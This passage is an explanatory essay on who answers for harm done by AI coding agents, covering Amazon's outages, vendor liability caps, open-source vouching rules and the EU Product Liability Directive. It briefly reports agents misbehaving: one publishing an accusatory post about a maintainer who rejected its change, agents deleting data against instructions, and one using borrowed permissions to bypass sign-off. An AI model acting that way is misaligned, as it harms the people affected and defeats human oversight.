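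In the invented example, specification left 1.4% of tasks with an uncaught error. If people can reverse 80% of those errors, the share of tasks with lasting harm falls to 0.28%, even if the supervisor is no more attentive. For work done by hand, the same reversal rate cuts the share from 0.95% to 0.19%. A 48-hour delay doesn't help with an error that nobody discovers for a month, or with an email that has already been sent.

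Amazon's response relied more on people, and its extent is disputed. After several outages on its shopping site in March 2026, a briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the common factors in a "trend of incidents", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Fortune (2026) also reported a plan for more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

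Amazon denied introducing any new approval rule for engineers who use AI. It said that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called this a user error too, and said its systems had let the error spread further than it should have. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes a temporary tightening of checks but repeats Amazon's denial that junior engineers need senior approval for every AI-assisted change. Senior sign-off is therefore better described as a reported plan than an established Amazon policy.

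### What the makers' terms leave to the user

When an agent damages a business, the contract usually decides who pays. In mid-2025, Anthropic's commercial terms made customers responsible for judging whether an output suited their purpose and needed human review. With some exceptions, the terms capped each side's liability at the fees the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. OpenAI's terms for individuals at about that time set the limit at 12 months' payments or $100, whichever was greater.

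If a contract caps liability at 12 months of fees, a firm that pays $200 a month can recover at most $2,400, even if the agent destroys $1 million of data. A user who uses a model through another company's product, as PocketOS did, may have no contract with the model's developer.

In a security bulletin about Kiro, AWS (2025) similarly recommends that customers set their own security controls under a "shared responsibility" model, in which AWS is responsible for the service and customers are responsible for their own settings.

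There is a reasonable case for such terms, because the maker cannot see which databases a customer has connected or what they are worth, and a $200 subscription is too little to insure the customer's whole business. But only the maker can make the agent choose destructive actions less often, and with a low cap it pays little of the resulting loss. Most of its incentive to prevent these failures therefore has to come from its reputation. That incentive worked quite well for Replit, whose failure became famous within days, but it would work less well if a failure stayed private.

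### Open-source projects that require a human to vouch

Open-source projects receive changes from strangers with whom they have no contract, and some now require a person to vouch for each change. The Linux kernel project has long asked contributors to add a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that they have the right to submit the code. Its guidance on AI forbids agents to add that line. The person submitting the change must review all AI-generated code, add the line themselves and take full responsibility for the code. They should also name the AI tool in a separate line.

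In early 2026, LLVM, which makes tools for building compilers, adopted a policy requiring contributors to read AI-written material before asking anyone else to review it, and to be able to answer questions about it. The project also bars the use of AI on the easy tasks it sets aside for newcomers, because those tasks are meant to teach. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions altogether in 2024.

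Wang and colleagues describe the kind of incident these projects want to avoid. An autonomous coding agent submitted a change to an open-source project, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it because AI had written it. The agent then looked up information about the maintainer and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. If the change had come from a named contributor, the maintainer would at least have had someone to complain to.

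A signature can't prove that the signer read the code, but maintainers can ask a few questions about it and turn away people who repeatedly can't answer them. The rule also moves the first review from the volunteers to the contributor, which is fair because the contributor saved time by using AI.

### The new EU Product Liability Directive

Contracts and project rules do little to help outsiders injured by faulty software. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It expressly covers software, whether installed or used over the internet, and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces continues to govern older products, although a substantial update can bring one under the new rules.

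The directive protects individuals, not companies. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them a kind of damage the directive covers, but does not have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Proving a defect in an AI system could be very hard for someone who has no access to its records. A court can therefore order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the claimant has shown that this is likely. The company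 can try to rebut each presumption.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty software in a car injures a passenger | Yes | Personal injury |
| An agent permanently destroys someone's family photographs | Yes, if it was defective | Data not used for professional purposes |
| An agent deletes a rental firm's reservations | No | Professional data |
| The firm loses a weekend's income | No | Purely financial loss |
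| A customer misses a day of holiday | No | Purely financial loss or inconvenience |

Wang and colleagues describe a user who asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and lost a folder holding about 15 years of photographs. A user who could restore such files from a backup for free would have little or no loss to claim for.

The directive largely excludes business losses because its purpose is to compensate individuals for injury and for damage to their property and data. Legislators leave companies to protect themselves through contracts, insurance and national law. The exclusion for data is particularly broad because it covers data used professionally even if the owner also uses it privately. A freelance photographer who keeps client work and family pictures in one folder could therefore claim only for the family pictures. Large companies can negotiate better contract terms,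 but a firm the size of PocketOS usually has to accept the standard ones.

If a carmaker sells a car with defective AI-written braking software, it is liable to a passenger it injures, regardless of which engineer approved the code, and it cannot exclude that liability in its terms of use. Whether the coding agent's maker would also be liable is less clear, since the agent helped to make the software but is not part of the car. The directive does not cover open-source volunteers when they develop or supply software without a commercial purpose, but a company that builds their code into its product is liable for defects in it.

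Courts may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, so a company could still argue that the owner of the photographs was partly to blame for clicking "allow". How much that click should count depends on what the screen showed them.

### Whether the person who approves a change should answer for it

In *Own the Outer Loop*, the engineer Addy Osmani (2026) argues that in all these cases agents can do the work, but a person must decide whether to release it and be able to explain what changed, why it was safe and what will happen if it is wrong. He argues this because an agent cannot bear the consequences of its choices.

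He is right that someone specific should have to explain the decision. If five people each assume another has checked a change, naming one of them in advance gives that person a reason to look. Casner and Schooler's pilots, for example, daydreamed less when in charge of the controls than when only monitoring. A human approver may also know something that was not in the request, such as the shop's rule about vouchers. An engineer who could escape blame by saying "the agent wrote it" would have less reason to learn what it wrote.

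The rule is weak in the three incidents above because nobody is known to have approved the deletions. Lemkin had forbidden changes, Crane had asked for something else, and at AWS the agent's borrowed permissions let it bypass the sign-off. Responsibility for an action that nobody reviewed has to depend on what happened earlier, such as who gave the agent its access, who knew how far that access reached, and who built a system in which one command could delete everything. On that basis, Replit deserves most of the blame for the shared database, while Crane and Railway share the blame for the token.

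Even when someone approves a change, the approval can be a formality. Suppose a senior engineer has four hours a day to sign off 80 changes, or three minutes for each. If each one alters 61 lines, the median He and colleagues found, the engineer has to read about 20 lines a minute, with no time to run anything or ask a question. The engineer could refuse to sign, but may not feel free to if the company has ordered staff to double their output. Blaming the engineer for a missed fault would then create a moral crumple zone, because the managers who set the quota would be more responsible.

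Osmani acknowledges that agents can ship more than people can review. He cites a Wharton study in which people accepted wrong AI answers nearly three-quarters of the time and felt more confident than they would have without the AI. He proposes automating routine inspection and keeping people for sampling, setting limits and deciding on releases. Engineers can answer for the changes they review properly, but the company should answer for its decision to rely on automatic checks for the rest.

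Approval is most useful before an irreversible action, provided the approver can see what the action will do. Crane wants hosting companies to make a person type a volume's name before deleting it, in a way that an agent cannot complete. The name would have to be meaningful, because the command that deleted his data identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, and a tired programmer could easily have approved it. A programmer would have been much less likely to approve the command by mistake if it had come with the warning "This will delete the live database and all its backups."
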